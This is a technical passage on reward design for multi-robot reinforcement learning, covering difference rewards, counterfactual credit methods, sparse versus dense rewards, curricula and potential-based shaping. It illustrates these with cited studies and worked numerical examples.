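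In *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Knowledge* (Colby, Curran and colleagues, 2014), each rover knew only its own state and action and the team score, which a central station broadcast. From these it learned to estimate how the team score depended on its own state and action. Its reward was the broadcast score minus its estimate for a default state and action. This helps only if the default varies with the situation, because subtracting the same number every time would not change which policies score best.

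In the smaller test, 10 rovers explored 10 sites for 25 steps, and in the larger one 100 rovers explored 100 sites. Each rover had a population of 25 networks, which evolved for 3,000 generations in the smaller test and 5,000 in the larger. The program favoured networks that earned higher rewards.

| | 10 rovers | 100 rovers |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated difference reward, compared with shared reward** | 23% better | 49% better |
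| **Estimated difference reward, as a share of the exact one's performance** | 88% | 79% |

By these figures, the exact difference reward beat the shared reward by about 40% with 10 rovers and 89% with 100. The larger advantage with 100 rovers fits the argument that a shared reward becomes noisier as the team grows. The estimate was less accurate in the larger team, but it still gave better results than no estimate.

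### Tasks that need several robots at once

Suppose site A is worth 10 only if two rovers are there at the same time. A rover that arrives alone has a difference reward of 0, because the team scores nothing at A with or without it. Going to A was half of a good plan, but the rover gets the same reward as it would for driving into an empty crater. If two rovers arrive together, each has a difference reward of 10, because the team would lose the 10 if either were absent. But they first have to meet there by chance. If each rover visits one of 20 sites at random, two particular rovers both choose A once in 400 attempts on average, and three particular rovers all do so once in 8,000.

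Researchers call such tasks tightly coupled. Zerbel and Tumer point out in *The Power of Suggestion* that better-tuned rewards only partly solve the problem, because the robots still have to find useful joint actions at random.

The method known as D++, from Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, adds imagined partners instead of removing the robot. The program places k copies of robot i beside it and calculates how much the team score would rise:

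G(z with k copies of robot i) − G(z)

With one imagined copy at A, the lone rover's team would score 10 instead of 0, so the rover is rewarded for going where a partner would make it useful. Once a real partner arrives, another copy adds nothing to the score, and the rover receives the ordinary difference reward of 10.

If the reward for an imagined success is too high, the robots may have no reason to work together. Suppose A and B are each worth 10 and each need two rovers. Rover 1 waits at A and rover 2 at B. If each receives the full 10 for its imagined partner, neither can increase its reward by joining the other, because a real success also earns 10. The team scores nothing while both rovers collect the maximum reward. If the program gives only 5 for an imagined success, a rover can double its reward by joining its teammate. Imagined copies also help only when the missing partner is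 the same kind of robot. A digging robot that needs a truck beside it gains nothing from an imagined second digger.

Another approach leaves the reward alone and makes the task easier at first. Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer, in *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, gradually changed the size of the area and the number of robots each subtask needed. They found that this made learning easier when rewards were rare because many robots had to act together to earn one.

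### Estimating the counterfactual

In the rover example, a list of sites and positions is enough to calculate the score without rover 1. If the designer has no formula for the score but has a simulator that can return to an earlier moment, the program can replay that moment once for each robot. With neither, the program has to learn to predict what would have happened.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, by Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021), compares three ways of doing this. The first, Dr.Reinforce, requires a known reward function R. Instead of removing the robot, it subtracts the average reward over all the actions the robot might have taken, weighted by how likely its policy πᵢ was to choose each one:

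ΔRᵢ = R(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b | s) R(s, (a₋ᵢ, b)), summed over robot i's possible actions b

Suppose rover 1 is equally likely to choose A, B or C while rover 2 is at A and rover 3 is at B. The team scores 16 if rover 1 chooses A or B and 20 if it chooses C, an average of 17.33. Subtracting this average from each score gives rover 1 a credit of −1.33 for A or B and +2.67 for C, so it learns to go to C.

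The second method, Dr.ReinforceR, is for cases where the designer can't write down the team's reward function. During training, a neural network learns to predict the reward for each situation and joint action, and the program uses the network's predictions to calculate the average.

The third method, COMA (short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), subtracts the same kind of average but applies it to the return:

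Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b | s) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

Here Q is a critic's estimate of the team's return from the current step onward. Q is harder to learn than the immediate reward because the return that follows a given action changes as the robots' policies change.

Castellini and colleagues tested the methods on a rover task and on a game in which predators chased a randomly moving prey. With three rovers, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies. With eight, both did worse than Dr.Reinforce, which used the true reward function. In the chasing game, Dr.ReinforceR did almost as well as Dr.Reinforce, while COMA learned little with eight predators.

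Dr.Reinforce has a weakness that these results don't show. It credits an action with the discounted sum of ΔRᵢ over the current step and all later ones. But at each later step, the subtracted average equals the reward that the robot's own policy would earn on average, so the later terms average out to zero whatever the robot does now. A rover that has to drive for five steps before it can score would get no useful signal about the first four. COMA avoids this problem because its critic includes future rewards before the subtraction. Subtracting the reward the team would get without the robot, or with the robot taking a fixed default action, also avoids it, because the later terms then don't average out to zero.

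COMA can assign the wrong credit even when its critic is accurate. Suppose the critic predicts returns of about 100 with an error of 3. If one robot's choice of action changes the return by only 0.3, the error is ten times as large as the effect. The critic also learns only from the actions the robots took, so it has to extrapolate to estimate the results of the others.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) measured how large this problem can be. In its simulation, four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fought a spreading fire on a 64-by-64 grid. At each step, each of these eight units chose a movement and a way of fighting the fire. The simulator could replay any step with the same random events, so it could calculate how much burning each unit had prevented in that step.

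Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each kind of reward, using the same learning algorithm, and tested them all on thirty new fires. The burn score is the time each cell spent burning, up to a limit, averaged over the map.

| Reward | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 20.9% |
| Individual reward for treating cells in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
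| Learned credit, similar to COMA | 27.0% |

The exact difference reward beat each of the other three rewards in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds. It still beat the individual and shared rewards when Moghaddasi changed the rules so that ground crews had to carry water and could start firebreaks from burned land. The scores were then 11.3% for the difference reward, 17.5% for the individual and 21.2% for the shared (lower is better).

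The difference reward performed best even though the program calculated only the burning prevented in the current step. A firebreak may provide most of its benefit many steps after a crew clears it. On one fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance, the ground crews mostly put water directly on the flames.

Moghaddasi then examined four of the learned critics. Their predictions explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's return, but they gave individual actions 9 to 16 times too much credit. When Moghaddasi ran more replays at earlier moments to reduce the noise in the comparison, this rose to 20 to 42 times. Each critic also ranked the 20 possible actions in almost the same order for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as it had before training. The critics sometimes gave an action credit even when every alternative led to the same result in every replay.

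This evidence comes from one simulator and one version of COMA, and the policies of half the teams trained with learned credit stopped changing, but fixing that didn't improve their scores. An engineer who uses a learned critic should therefore check its credit against replays of at least a few moments, rather than rely on how well the critic predicts the return.

If the fire spreads differently by chance in the replay, the difference between the two runs mostly reflects luck. In an earlier version of the simulator, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times as large with separate random events as with the same ones. With separate events, nearly half of the rewards were negative, even though fighting the fire could never make it worse.

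### Rewarding time free of collisions

Small swarm robots usually can't calculate a team score. They may have only a few kilobytes of memory and no way of knowing how many items the others have collected. They can, however, measure time. Erusalimchik (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Robot Coordination Based on Resource Spending Velocity*, used this to define a reward called the Effectiveness Index. Each time two robots are about to collide, the robot chooses a way to avoid the collision, such as backing away or turning at random. It then measures the time C that it spends resolving the conflict and the time P that it can work before the next one. Ignoring other costs such as fuel, the index is

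EI = C / (C + P)

A lower value is better because it means the robot spends a smaller share of its time avoiding others. Erusalimchik tested the index on simulated foraging robots and on three AIBO robot dogs, and reports better results than earlier methods of choosing how to avoid collisions.

But a robot can lower its own index by making its teammates do the avoiding. Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, describe this index and the simpler reward Ω = P − C as self-interested and generally not aligned with the swarm's goal. An aligned version of the index, AEI, is based on the difference reward. So is the reward that they use in their own experiments:

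Δ = βP − αC − (n − 1)(α + β)C̄

The constant β is the benefit of a second of free work, α is the penalty for a second spent on a collision, and n is the number of robots. The last term penalises the robot for the time its teammates lose, where C̄ is the average loss per teammate. Without this robot, they would have spent that time working, so each lost second reduces the team's reward by α plus the β they could have earned.

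For example, robot 1 meets robot 2 and can push through or back off. The table shows invented times for the next 20 seconds, with α and β set to 1.

| | Push through | Back off |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1's collision time, C** | 2 | 5 |
| **Robot 1's free time, P** | 18 | 15 |
| **Time robot 2 loses** | 6 | 1 |
| **EI (lower is better)** | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| **Ω (higher is better)** | 16 | 10 |
| **Δ (higher is better)** | 4 | 8 |

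Both self-interested rewards favour pushing through, while Δ favours backing off. Here Δ equals the difference reward. If robot 1 pushes through, it scores 18 − 2 = 16 and robot 2 scores 14 − 6 = 8, for a total of 24. Without robot 1, robot 2 would score 20, so robot 1's difference reward is 24 − 20 = 4.

A real robot can't see how much time the others lose because of it, so it has to estimate C̄ from what it can measure itself, and Δ is only as well aligned as that estimate is accurate. The method also assumes that time free of collisions is productive. A robot that drives off to an empty corner avoids collisions but delivers nothing. The risk is smaller in these systems because the robots learn only how to respond to collisions, while fixed programs handle searching and carrying.

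Shtossel and Kaminka trained simulated foraging robots with a very small memory. Each robot had a separate two-state learner for each of its eight sensors and combined their recommendations, instead of using one table covering every combination of sensor readings. This cut the number of states from 256 to 16, and the robots did about as well as with the full table. The comparison shows that learning with these rewards can fit on a tiny robot, but it doesn't measure how much the aligned reward improved on the self-interested ones.

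### Microscopic robots moving a rod

*Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (Heuthe, Panizon and colleagues, 2024) applied the difference reward to real hardware. The robots were silica spheres six thousandths of a millimetre across, with a carbon cap on one side. Heating the cap with a laser made the sphere swim through the surrounding liquid. The system could steer up to 200 spheres at once, but the researchers mostly trained and tested groups of 25 to 40.

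The first task was to rotate a rod about 17 times as long as a robot was wide. A single robot could hardly move it. After each ten-second action, a camera measured how far the rod had turned. For each robot, a computer then simulated the same ten seconds without that robot and compared the result with what had really happened:

rᵢ = β(P − P₋ᵢ × P / P_sim)

P is the measured rotation, P₋ᵢ is the simulated rotation without robot i, P_sim is the simulated rotation with every robot, and β only sets the scale. The ratio P / P_sim corrects for errors in the simulator. Suppose the real rod turned 4°, while the simulator predicted 5° with all the robots and 4° without robot i. Robot i would get no credit without the correction, which scales the predicted rotation without it from 4° to 3.2° and so gives it credit for 0.8°. This correction is unreliable when P_sim is close to zero, because small errors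 can then make the ratio very large.

The robots were so small that random thermal motion pushed them around almost as strongly as the laser did. Moghaddasi could repeat a simulated fire exactly, but the researchers couldn't repeat this motion in a simulation, so they left it out of the counterfactual. Adding fresh noise would have made the reward more variable.

The robots learned to rotate the rod through physical trials alone. At first they moved at random. After about ten episodes they had learned to approach the rod, and between the twentieth and fortieth they learned to push its two ends in opposite directions. The reward counted rotation in either direction, so the teams learned to turn the rod clockwise in some training runs and anticlockwise in others.

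In simulations of the rotation task, Heuthe and colleagues compared the counterfactual reward with a shared reward and with one they designed by hand, based on the turning force each robot exerted. Robots with the counterfactual reward learned faster than those with the shared reward and performed better in the end. The hand-designed reward led to a biased strategy and worse results.

For the second task, moving the rod to a chosen position and angle, the researchers only had to replace the measure of team performance. The new measure was the reduction in the average distance between points on the rod and the matching points on the target. They also gave every robot a bonus of 500 when the team succeeded, so this reward was partly shared. Training on the real robots would have taken too long, so they trained the policy in simulation and then transferred it to the hardware. The robots moved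 the rod to its target in more than 90% of trials. Fewer robots pushed at the same time than in the rotation task, which Heuthe and colleagues attribute to collisions and noise that the simulator didn't fully reproduce. Further training on the real robots did not improve performance.

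## Choosing how often to pay: sparse and dense rewards

Balch's football robots received a sparse reward, given only when somebody scored, while the microrobots that turned the rod received a dense one, given after every ten-second action. A sparse reward lets the designer specify the result and leave the method to the robots, but a team that acts at random may never achieve that result. A dense reward gives the robots something to learn from almost at once, but they tend to learn the method the designer had in mind.

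### Waiting for the first success

Suppose a team of n robots has to lift a beam, and every robot must choose the right action in the same step. At first each robot chooses at random and is right with probability 0.1. The chance that all n are right is 0.1ⁿ.

| Robots needed | Chance per attempt | Average attempts until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |

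If an attempt takes ten seconds, five robots need more than 11 days on average to lift the beam once. As with the rovers that had to meet at a site, a near miss earns no more reward than doing nothing. The chance of success shrinks with each further step in the task, because the probabilities multiply. If two robots have a 0.01 chance of making each joint choice correctly, their chance of making three correct choices in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million.

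The designer could instead reward each robot for gripping the beam correctly, whatever its teammates do. It would then take about 22 attempts on average for all five robots to receive at least one reward. But if pushing the beam along the floor were faster, the robots would have little incentive to try it.

Ready-made skills can also make robots more likely to receive a sparse reward, without any change to the reward. Balch's robot footballers could already move to the ball, so their games produced goals from the start and a sparse reward was enough.

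### Progress rewards on real robots

Matarić (1994), in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, compared three ways of rewarding a group of up to four real robots that collected pucks and carried them home. Each robot chose among wandering, spreading out, homing and resting, based on whether it was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether its internal clock showed night, when it was supposed to rest at home. These four conditions combine into 16 situations, so with four behaviours each robot had 64 values to learn. Matarić programmed grasping, dropping and obstacle avoidance in advance.

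The sparsest version rewarded a robot only for dropping a puck at home. The second version used event rewards, which were positive for picking up a puck, dropping it at home or waking up at home, and negative for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else.

The third version added two progress estimators to the event rewards. While a robot carried a puck, it gained reward for moving closer to home and lost reward for moving away. When it was near another robot, it gained reward for increasing the distance between them and lost reward otherwise. If a behaviour made no progress for a set time, the program stopped it and the robot tried another.

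Matarić ran 20 trials of 15 minutes with each version and measured how much of the correct policy the robots had learned.

| Reward | Learning rule | Share of the correct policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | Q-learning | at most a third |
| Event rewards | running totals | at least half, about 60% on average |
| Event rewards and progress estimators | running totals | at least two thirds |

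With running totals, a robot added up the reward it had received for each behaviour in each situation and chose the behaviour with the highest total. This made it vulnerable to lucky rewards. For example, if it wandered into the home area with a puck, it credited the delivery reward to wandering. The homing estimator reduced this problem by repeatedly rewarding the robot for heading home, so that these rewards outweighed the occasional lucky one.

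Radio delays often gave the robots wrong positions, and so wrong progress rewards, but the robots still quickly learned what to do with a puck. They had no progress estimator for finding pucks, which took them longer to learn. Learning also slowed as Matarić added robots, because they got in each other's way.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The delivery-only robots also used a different learning rule, and the progress estimators cut behaviours short as well as rewarding them. The score measured how closely the robots' learned policy matched one that Matarić had worked out by hand, not how many pucks they delivered. She had tested that policy against alternatives, but robots whose reward steers them towards their designer's policy will score well on this measure.

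*Reinforcement Learning in the Multi-Robot Domain* (Matarić, 1997) again describes four foraging robots that learned with event rewards and progress estimators. Neither kind of reward was social, and Matarić noted that robots rewarded individually find it hard to learn to give way. She tried social rewards, including the vicarious reward, in the separate three-robot experiment that Balch described.

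In Balch's simulated foraging, Matarić's intermediate rewards produced no significant improvement over rewarding each robot for its own deliveries. Balch evaluated the teams after their policies had settled, whereas Matarić stopped after 15 minutes. Both results are consistent with progress rewards speeding up learning without changing the team's final performance.

### Complex behaviour from simple rewards

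In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated predators and prey. When a predator touched a prey, the predator gained 1 and the prey lost 1. At each step, both also lost 0.01 times the size of their forward acceleration plus 0.1 times their turning rate. In arenas with walls, they lost 0.1 for touching a wall. The prey's reward did not depend on other prey.

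The prey nevertheless formed groups. In an open world with predators, they herded, turning the same way and drawing closer together. Without predators they flocked, moving in the same direction without drawing closer. In a walled arena they swirled in a loop, whether or not predators were present.

Mi and colleagues found a reason for the herding by working out how the policy would steer a prey from every point in the arena. Each prey headed for the line where the two nearest predators were equally far away. A prey on either side of that line turns away from the nearer predator, which brings it back. All the prey therefore gather along the same lines and form a herd, although each one is only avoiding capture. The prey still moved in the same direction when retrained without information about which way their neighbours were facing, but their coordination disappeared without information about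 relative positions.

These rewards are simple, but only partly sparse. Contact is rare, while the movement penalty applies at every step. A prey that turns at a rate of 1 for ten steps loses as much reward as when a predator touches it. This penalty favours straight paths and may help keep the prey aligned. Training the prey without it would test this.

In the same study, robots had to spread out evenly inside a target shape, such as a star or the letter B. At each step a robot earned 1 if it was inside the shape, avoided collisions and met a third condition, and otherwise it earned 0. The third condition was

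|Σ ρₖpₖ / Σ ρₖ − pᵢ| ≤ 0.05

Here pᵢ is the robot's position and each pₖ is the position of a neighbour or an unoccupied cell that it senses. The weight ρₖ = ½(1 + cos(π‖pₖ − pᵢ‖ / r)) falls from 1 next to the robot to 0 at the edge of its sensing range r. To be rewarded, the robot therefore has to be almost exactly at the weighted average of these positions. If they are all to its right, their average is too, and the robot gets no reward until it moves right.

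The robots filled the middle of the shape and then spread towards its edges. This is less surprising than the herding, because the third condition already describes a way to spread out. Mi and colleagues compare the behaviour with an earlier mean-shift method for assembling shapes. Once the robots reach the shape, the reward is also far from sparse, because a robot that holds a good position can receive 1 at every remaining step of a 200-step episode. Herding is better evidence that complex behaviour can emerge without a reward that describes it.

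### Racing for position or for progress

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, compared a dense and a sparse reward for small racing drones. The dense reward was the distance by which the drone had moved closer to the next gate since the previous step:

r = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ

Under the sparse reward, a drone received 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost points for crashing and for turning fast.

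They first trained drones alone in simulation and gave each one 50 runs of three laps. The table shows the average lap time and the share of runs completed.

| Track | Progress reward | Gate and lap reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 4.76 s, 100% | 5.29 s, 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | no laps, 0% | 5.72 s, 98% |
| Complex track | 5.68 s, 98% | 6.42 s, 94% |
| Complex track with obstacles | no laps, 0% | 10.08 s, 0% |

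The progress reward produced faster drones on open tracks but failed whenever there were obstacles. The researchers had placed these so that a drone first had to fly away from the next gate, and Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward discouraging such detours. This seems to affect mainly exploration. Suppose a gate is 5 m away and the drone must retreat 2 m before flying 7 m forward. It loses 2 and then gains 7, for a total of 5, the same as for flying straight to the gate on an open track. But a drone that flies 4 m straight at the obstacle gains 4 immediately, while one that starts the detour loses 2 and discovers the later gain only if it happens to finish.

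The researchers then trained two drones against each other and kept the one that received more reward. With the gate and lap reward, this drone won an average of 91% of its simulated races against drones trained in the other ways. It beat the drone trained alone for progress in all 50 races on the open figure of eight and in 42 of 50 on the open complex track. It also succeeded on the tracks with obstacles. The drone trained alone with the same reward had failed on the complex track with obstacles, so the improvement there came from training with an opponent. Drones trained with the progress reward did not improve when the researchers added an opponent and a dense reward for overtaking, and they still failed on the tracks with obstacles.

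Pasumarti and colleagues describe their reward as one for winning, but a losing drone still receives 5 points at every gate. A lap has six gate passes and takes about five or six seconds, so the drone can receive a reward roughly once a second. This is sparse for a drone that chooses an action 50 times a second, but it is closer to Matarić's event rewards than to a single reward at the end of a race. Without the 5 points, a drone that had fallen behind would have received no reward for learning to fly through the gates.

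The drones also learned to take risks only when they had to. Against an active opponent, the drone averaged 5.9 m/s and passed the final gate at 8.3 m/s. After its opponent had crashed, those speeds fell to 5.3 m/s and 5.4 m/s. On the complex track, a drone that leads throughout a lap earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110, while one that stays behind earns 6 × 5 = 30. Suppose that flying fast raises the drone's chance of leading from 50% to 90% but makes it crash, and earn almost nothing, in one lap out of five. Against an opponent, fast flying then earns about 81 on average and cautious flying 70, but with no opponent left, fast flying earns only about 88 and cautious flying 110.

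Pasumarti and colleagues report both overtaking and blocking, although the reward had no term for either. In one real race, a drone with a small lead took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival outwards into the frame. The reward gave the leader no reason to avoid this, because the rival's crash made the leader's later gates and laps more valuable. Designers who use competition to train robots for shared spaces would need to consider whether such blocking is acceptable.

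The researchers tested the policies on real 32-gram drones without further training. On the figure-of-eight track, the competition-trained drone's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 m/s, compared with 0.76 m/s for the drone trained alone for progress. The competition-trained drone also crashed less often and was the only one to finish that track with obstacles. But each pairing flew only three real races. On the complex track, the competition-trained drone won two against the progress-trained one and drew the third. If the two drones were equally good, the competition-trained one would still win both decided races a quarter of the time.

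Transfer to real races also depended on the opponent. The competition-trained drone drew all three races against the drone trained with progress and overtaking rewards, even though that drone lost to every other opponent. The competition-trained drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start, apparently because it had not encountered some of the weaker drone's behaviour in training.

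### Fading out the dense reward

A designer can use a dense reward to teach basic skills and then remove it. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) did this with simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" that competed one-on-one at games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. A win earned +1,000 and a loss −1,000, and in sumo a draw gave both players −1,000. An untrained humanoid can't stand, so it would almost never win by acting at random.

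The reward at step t of a game was

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R, with the R term paid only at the last step

where sₜ is a dense reward for things like standing and approaching the goal, and R is the reward for the result. The weight αₜ started high and fell in a straight line to 0. This took 500 rounds of training in most games and 1,000 in penalty kicks, typically 10–15% of the total. For the remaining rounds, only the result counted.

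Sumo shows why the dense reward had to be removed. A humanoid received 5 per step for staying upright, and the discount factor was 0.995. The table gives the humanoid's discounted return if a game can last up to 500 steps, ignoring the smaller reward terms.

| Outcome | Result reward only | Result reward and standing bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Win at step 100 | 606 | 1,000 |
| Even chance of winning or losing at step 100 | 0 | 394 |
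| Draw at step 500 | −82 | 837 |

With the result reward alone, a humanoid should choose an attack that succeeds half the time over a draw, but adding the standing bonus makes the draw worth more than twice as much as the attack.

When Bansal and colleagues left the dense reward on for some players, the sumo wrestlers stood up and moved to the centre of the ring. In penalty kicks, the defender learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Players trained with a fading dense reward beat them clearly and needed less experience to learn.

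*Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* reports a similar pattern in a strategy game with many units, a setting further from robotics. According to this 2023 paper, teams trained only on sparse rewards won almost no games, and teams trained only on dense rewards levelled off at a win rate of about 50%. Switching from the dense reward to one based on the number of cities owned raised the win rate to 85%, and then switching to a reward for winning raised it above 90%. The intermediate reward let the teams approach the final goal in stages.

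### Making the task easier first

A curriculum like that of Rockefeller and colleagues keeps the reward sparse but makes early successes common enough to learn from. In the beam example, training could start with a beam light enough for two robots, which they would lift after about 100 attempts. Once each robot chose correctly 90% of the time, a third could join them to lift a heavier beam. The chance of success would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about one in 12. If the fourth and fifth robots were added in the same way, the first successes at all four stages would take about 141 attempts in total, plus the practice between stages, compared with 100,000 attempts without the curriculum. The method depends on having easier versions of the task that need the same skills.

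Too much variety early in training can also prevent learning. When Bansal and colleagues placed the ball and players at widely varying positions from the beginning of training, the kicker couldn't learn to kick. When they kept the positions fixed, it learned to kick only from the place it had practised. Starting with small variations and gradually increasing them solved both problems.

In a competitive task, the right difficulty also depends on the opponent. *MAESTRO* (2023) describes a program that chooses both the level and the opponent for each stage of training. It favours combinations with high regret, which is the estimated gap between the reward the learner gets and the reward it could get. In a laser-tag game, the program first chose larger mazes. As the opponents improved, it switched to smaller mazes with many walls, where the players met sooner and more often.

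In self-play, each learner faces opponents that improve along with it, so the difficulty rises gradually without a separate schedule. A player that wins about half its games learns from nearly every result, while a beginner that beats an expert once in a thousand games learns little from the other 999. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports six successive phases of strategy in simulated hide-and-seek, each of which pressured the other side to adapt.

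But always training against the latest opponent can let one player get so far ahead that the other never catches up. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose opponents from earlier stages of training. In sumo, they matched players trained against different ranges of past opponents. Humanoids did best with opponents from the most recent half of training, winning 63% of their games, compared with 25% for those that had faced only the latest version. Ants did best with opponents from the whole of training, winning 50% compared with 34%. The researchers suspect the difference arises because an untrained ant still gives some resistance in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over.

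Self-play doesn't solve the problem of getting a first success. Two humanoids that can't stand learn little from competing, which is why Bansal and colleagues also needed the fading reward. Self-play also requires opponents, so for a warehouse team, the gradual increase in difficulty would have to come from the orders or the floor plan.

### Deciding for a particular team

An engineer can start by running the untrained team and counting successes. If all N independent attempts fail, the chance of success per attempt is below 3/N, with about 95% confidence. For example, a team that fails 3,000 times in a row probably succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. If successes are common enough for the available training time, a sparse reward avoids tying the robots to one method.

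If rewards are too rare and the task has an easier version, a curriculum is the natural choice, because the reward can stay tied to the result. If there is no easier version but the robots lack a basic skill such as standing, a temporary dense reward can teach it. This usually requires a simulator because training takes so many steps. Bansal and colleagues collected 409,600 steps in each round, so fading out the dense reward over 500 rounds took about 205 million steps. A single real robot taking ten steps a second would need almost eight months to collect that many.

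Robots that have to learn on a real floor within minutes, as Matarić's did, may need dense rewards throughout. Rewarding progress towards home suits an open floor, but rewarding a robot for reaching points along the way is safer where it may first have to move away from its goal. An engineer who keeps a dense reward throughout training should also add up what a robot could collect from it over a whole episode without finishing the job. In the sumo example, a robot could collect 918 by standing still, while a win at the final step added only 82.

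## Adding guidance without changing the goal

A humanoid in the sumo game could get more reward from its standing bonus than from winning, so designers had to remove the bonus before training ended. They can avoid this problem by rewarding a robot when its situation improves and taking that reward back when the improvement is lost. These adjustments still guide the robot while it learns, but they add up to the same total whatever it does.

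This is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. A robot that moves from state s to state s′ receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the robot learns with.

### Why the payments cancel

Suppose a football robot has a potential of 0 far from the ball and 1 near it, and γ is 0.9. Approaching the ball adds a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Retreating on the next step adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is −0.9 after discounting, so the round trip adds nothing in total. If the designer had given 0.9 for each approach and no penalty for retreating, the robot could collect a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 4.7, by going back and forth for ever.

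The robot also gains nothing overall by staying near the ball. Each step there adds 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 to its reward. If it stays forever, the discounted penalties total 0.9, cancelling the 0.9 it received for approaching.

The same thing happens with any potentials and any route. Over T steps, the discounted shaping payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

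Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so these terms cancel and the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. Shaping then changes the robot's return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so it gives no policy an advantage over another.

A potential can fix the warehouse reward that gave 0.1 for every pick-up and 1 for every delivery, under which a robot did best by lifting an item and putting it back forever. The designer replaces the pick-up reward with a potential of 0.1 for carrying an item. With γ = 0.99, the robot now receives 0.099 for lifting the item and loses 0.1 for putting it down. After discounting, lifting and replacing the item is worth 0, while carrying items to a station 20 steps away is worth about 2.5, the same as without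 guidance.

### From one robot to a team

For a single learner, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change them, depending on how the world responds to the robot's actions. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this second result to cases where the designer already knows certain things about how the world responds. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular warehouse, but the designer would have to check.

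In a team, a robot's best policy depends on what its teammates do, so the corresponding result is about Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. If the teammates' policies stay fixed, shaping changes robot i's return by −Φᵢ(s₀) whichever policy it chooses, so its best replies stay the same. This is true of every robot, so the equilibria stay the same too. The robots may have different potentials, and some may have none.

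*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves the same result by another method. It also adds a converse, that if a shaping term doesn't have the potential-based form, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria.

Because shaping preserves the equilibria, it cannot repair a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour. Under Balch's individual reward for football, a robot might try defending sooner if given a potential for standing near its own goal, but after learning how much reward defending brings, it would still do better as a forward.

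The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the team will reach. A single Q-learner that explores enough will eventually find an optimal policy, so shaping changes only how long this takes. In a team, shaping one robot's reward changes what it tries early on, which changes what its teammates experience and learn. The team may then settle on a different equilibrium.

A result that Wiewiora proved for single learners in 2003, and that Devlin and Kudenko extended to teams, makes this easier to see. Shaping a Q-learner has the same effect as raising its initial estimates by the potential of each state. Let Q be the shaped robot's estimates and let Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s) be those of an unshaped robot. After one step, the shaped robot corrects its estimate in proportion to

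r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Regrouping the terms gives r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a), which is the unshaped robot's correction, so the two robots change their estimates by the same amount after the same experience. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so they rank the actions in the same order.

A designer can use these initial estimates to favour one equilibrium. At the narrow doorway, the designer could give robot 2 a higher potential in a waiting place beside the door instead of penalising it for going. Robot 2 would gain reward for pulling in and lose it again on leaving, so it would still be worth going through an empty doorway. Early in training, though, robot 2 would probably wait more often, and robot 1 could learn to go first. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will settle on this arrangement.

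### The coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko tested the effect of shaping in a small game based on one by Boutilier. Two players each choose between actions a and b. Player 1's first choice takes them both to a safe state or a risky one. The safe state leads to a reward of 9 whatever they do. In the risky state, they receive 10 if they choose the same action and −10 otherwise.

The game has three kinds of equilibrium: taking the safe route, matching on a, and matching on b. Choosing different actions is not an equilibrium, because player 1 could switch to the safe route and raise the reward from −10 to 9. If the players match with probability p, the risky route averages 10p − 10(1 − p), which exceeds the safe route's 9 only when p is above 0.95. Players that are still learning may find it hard to match that often.

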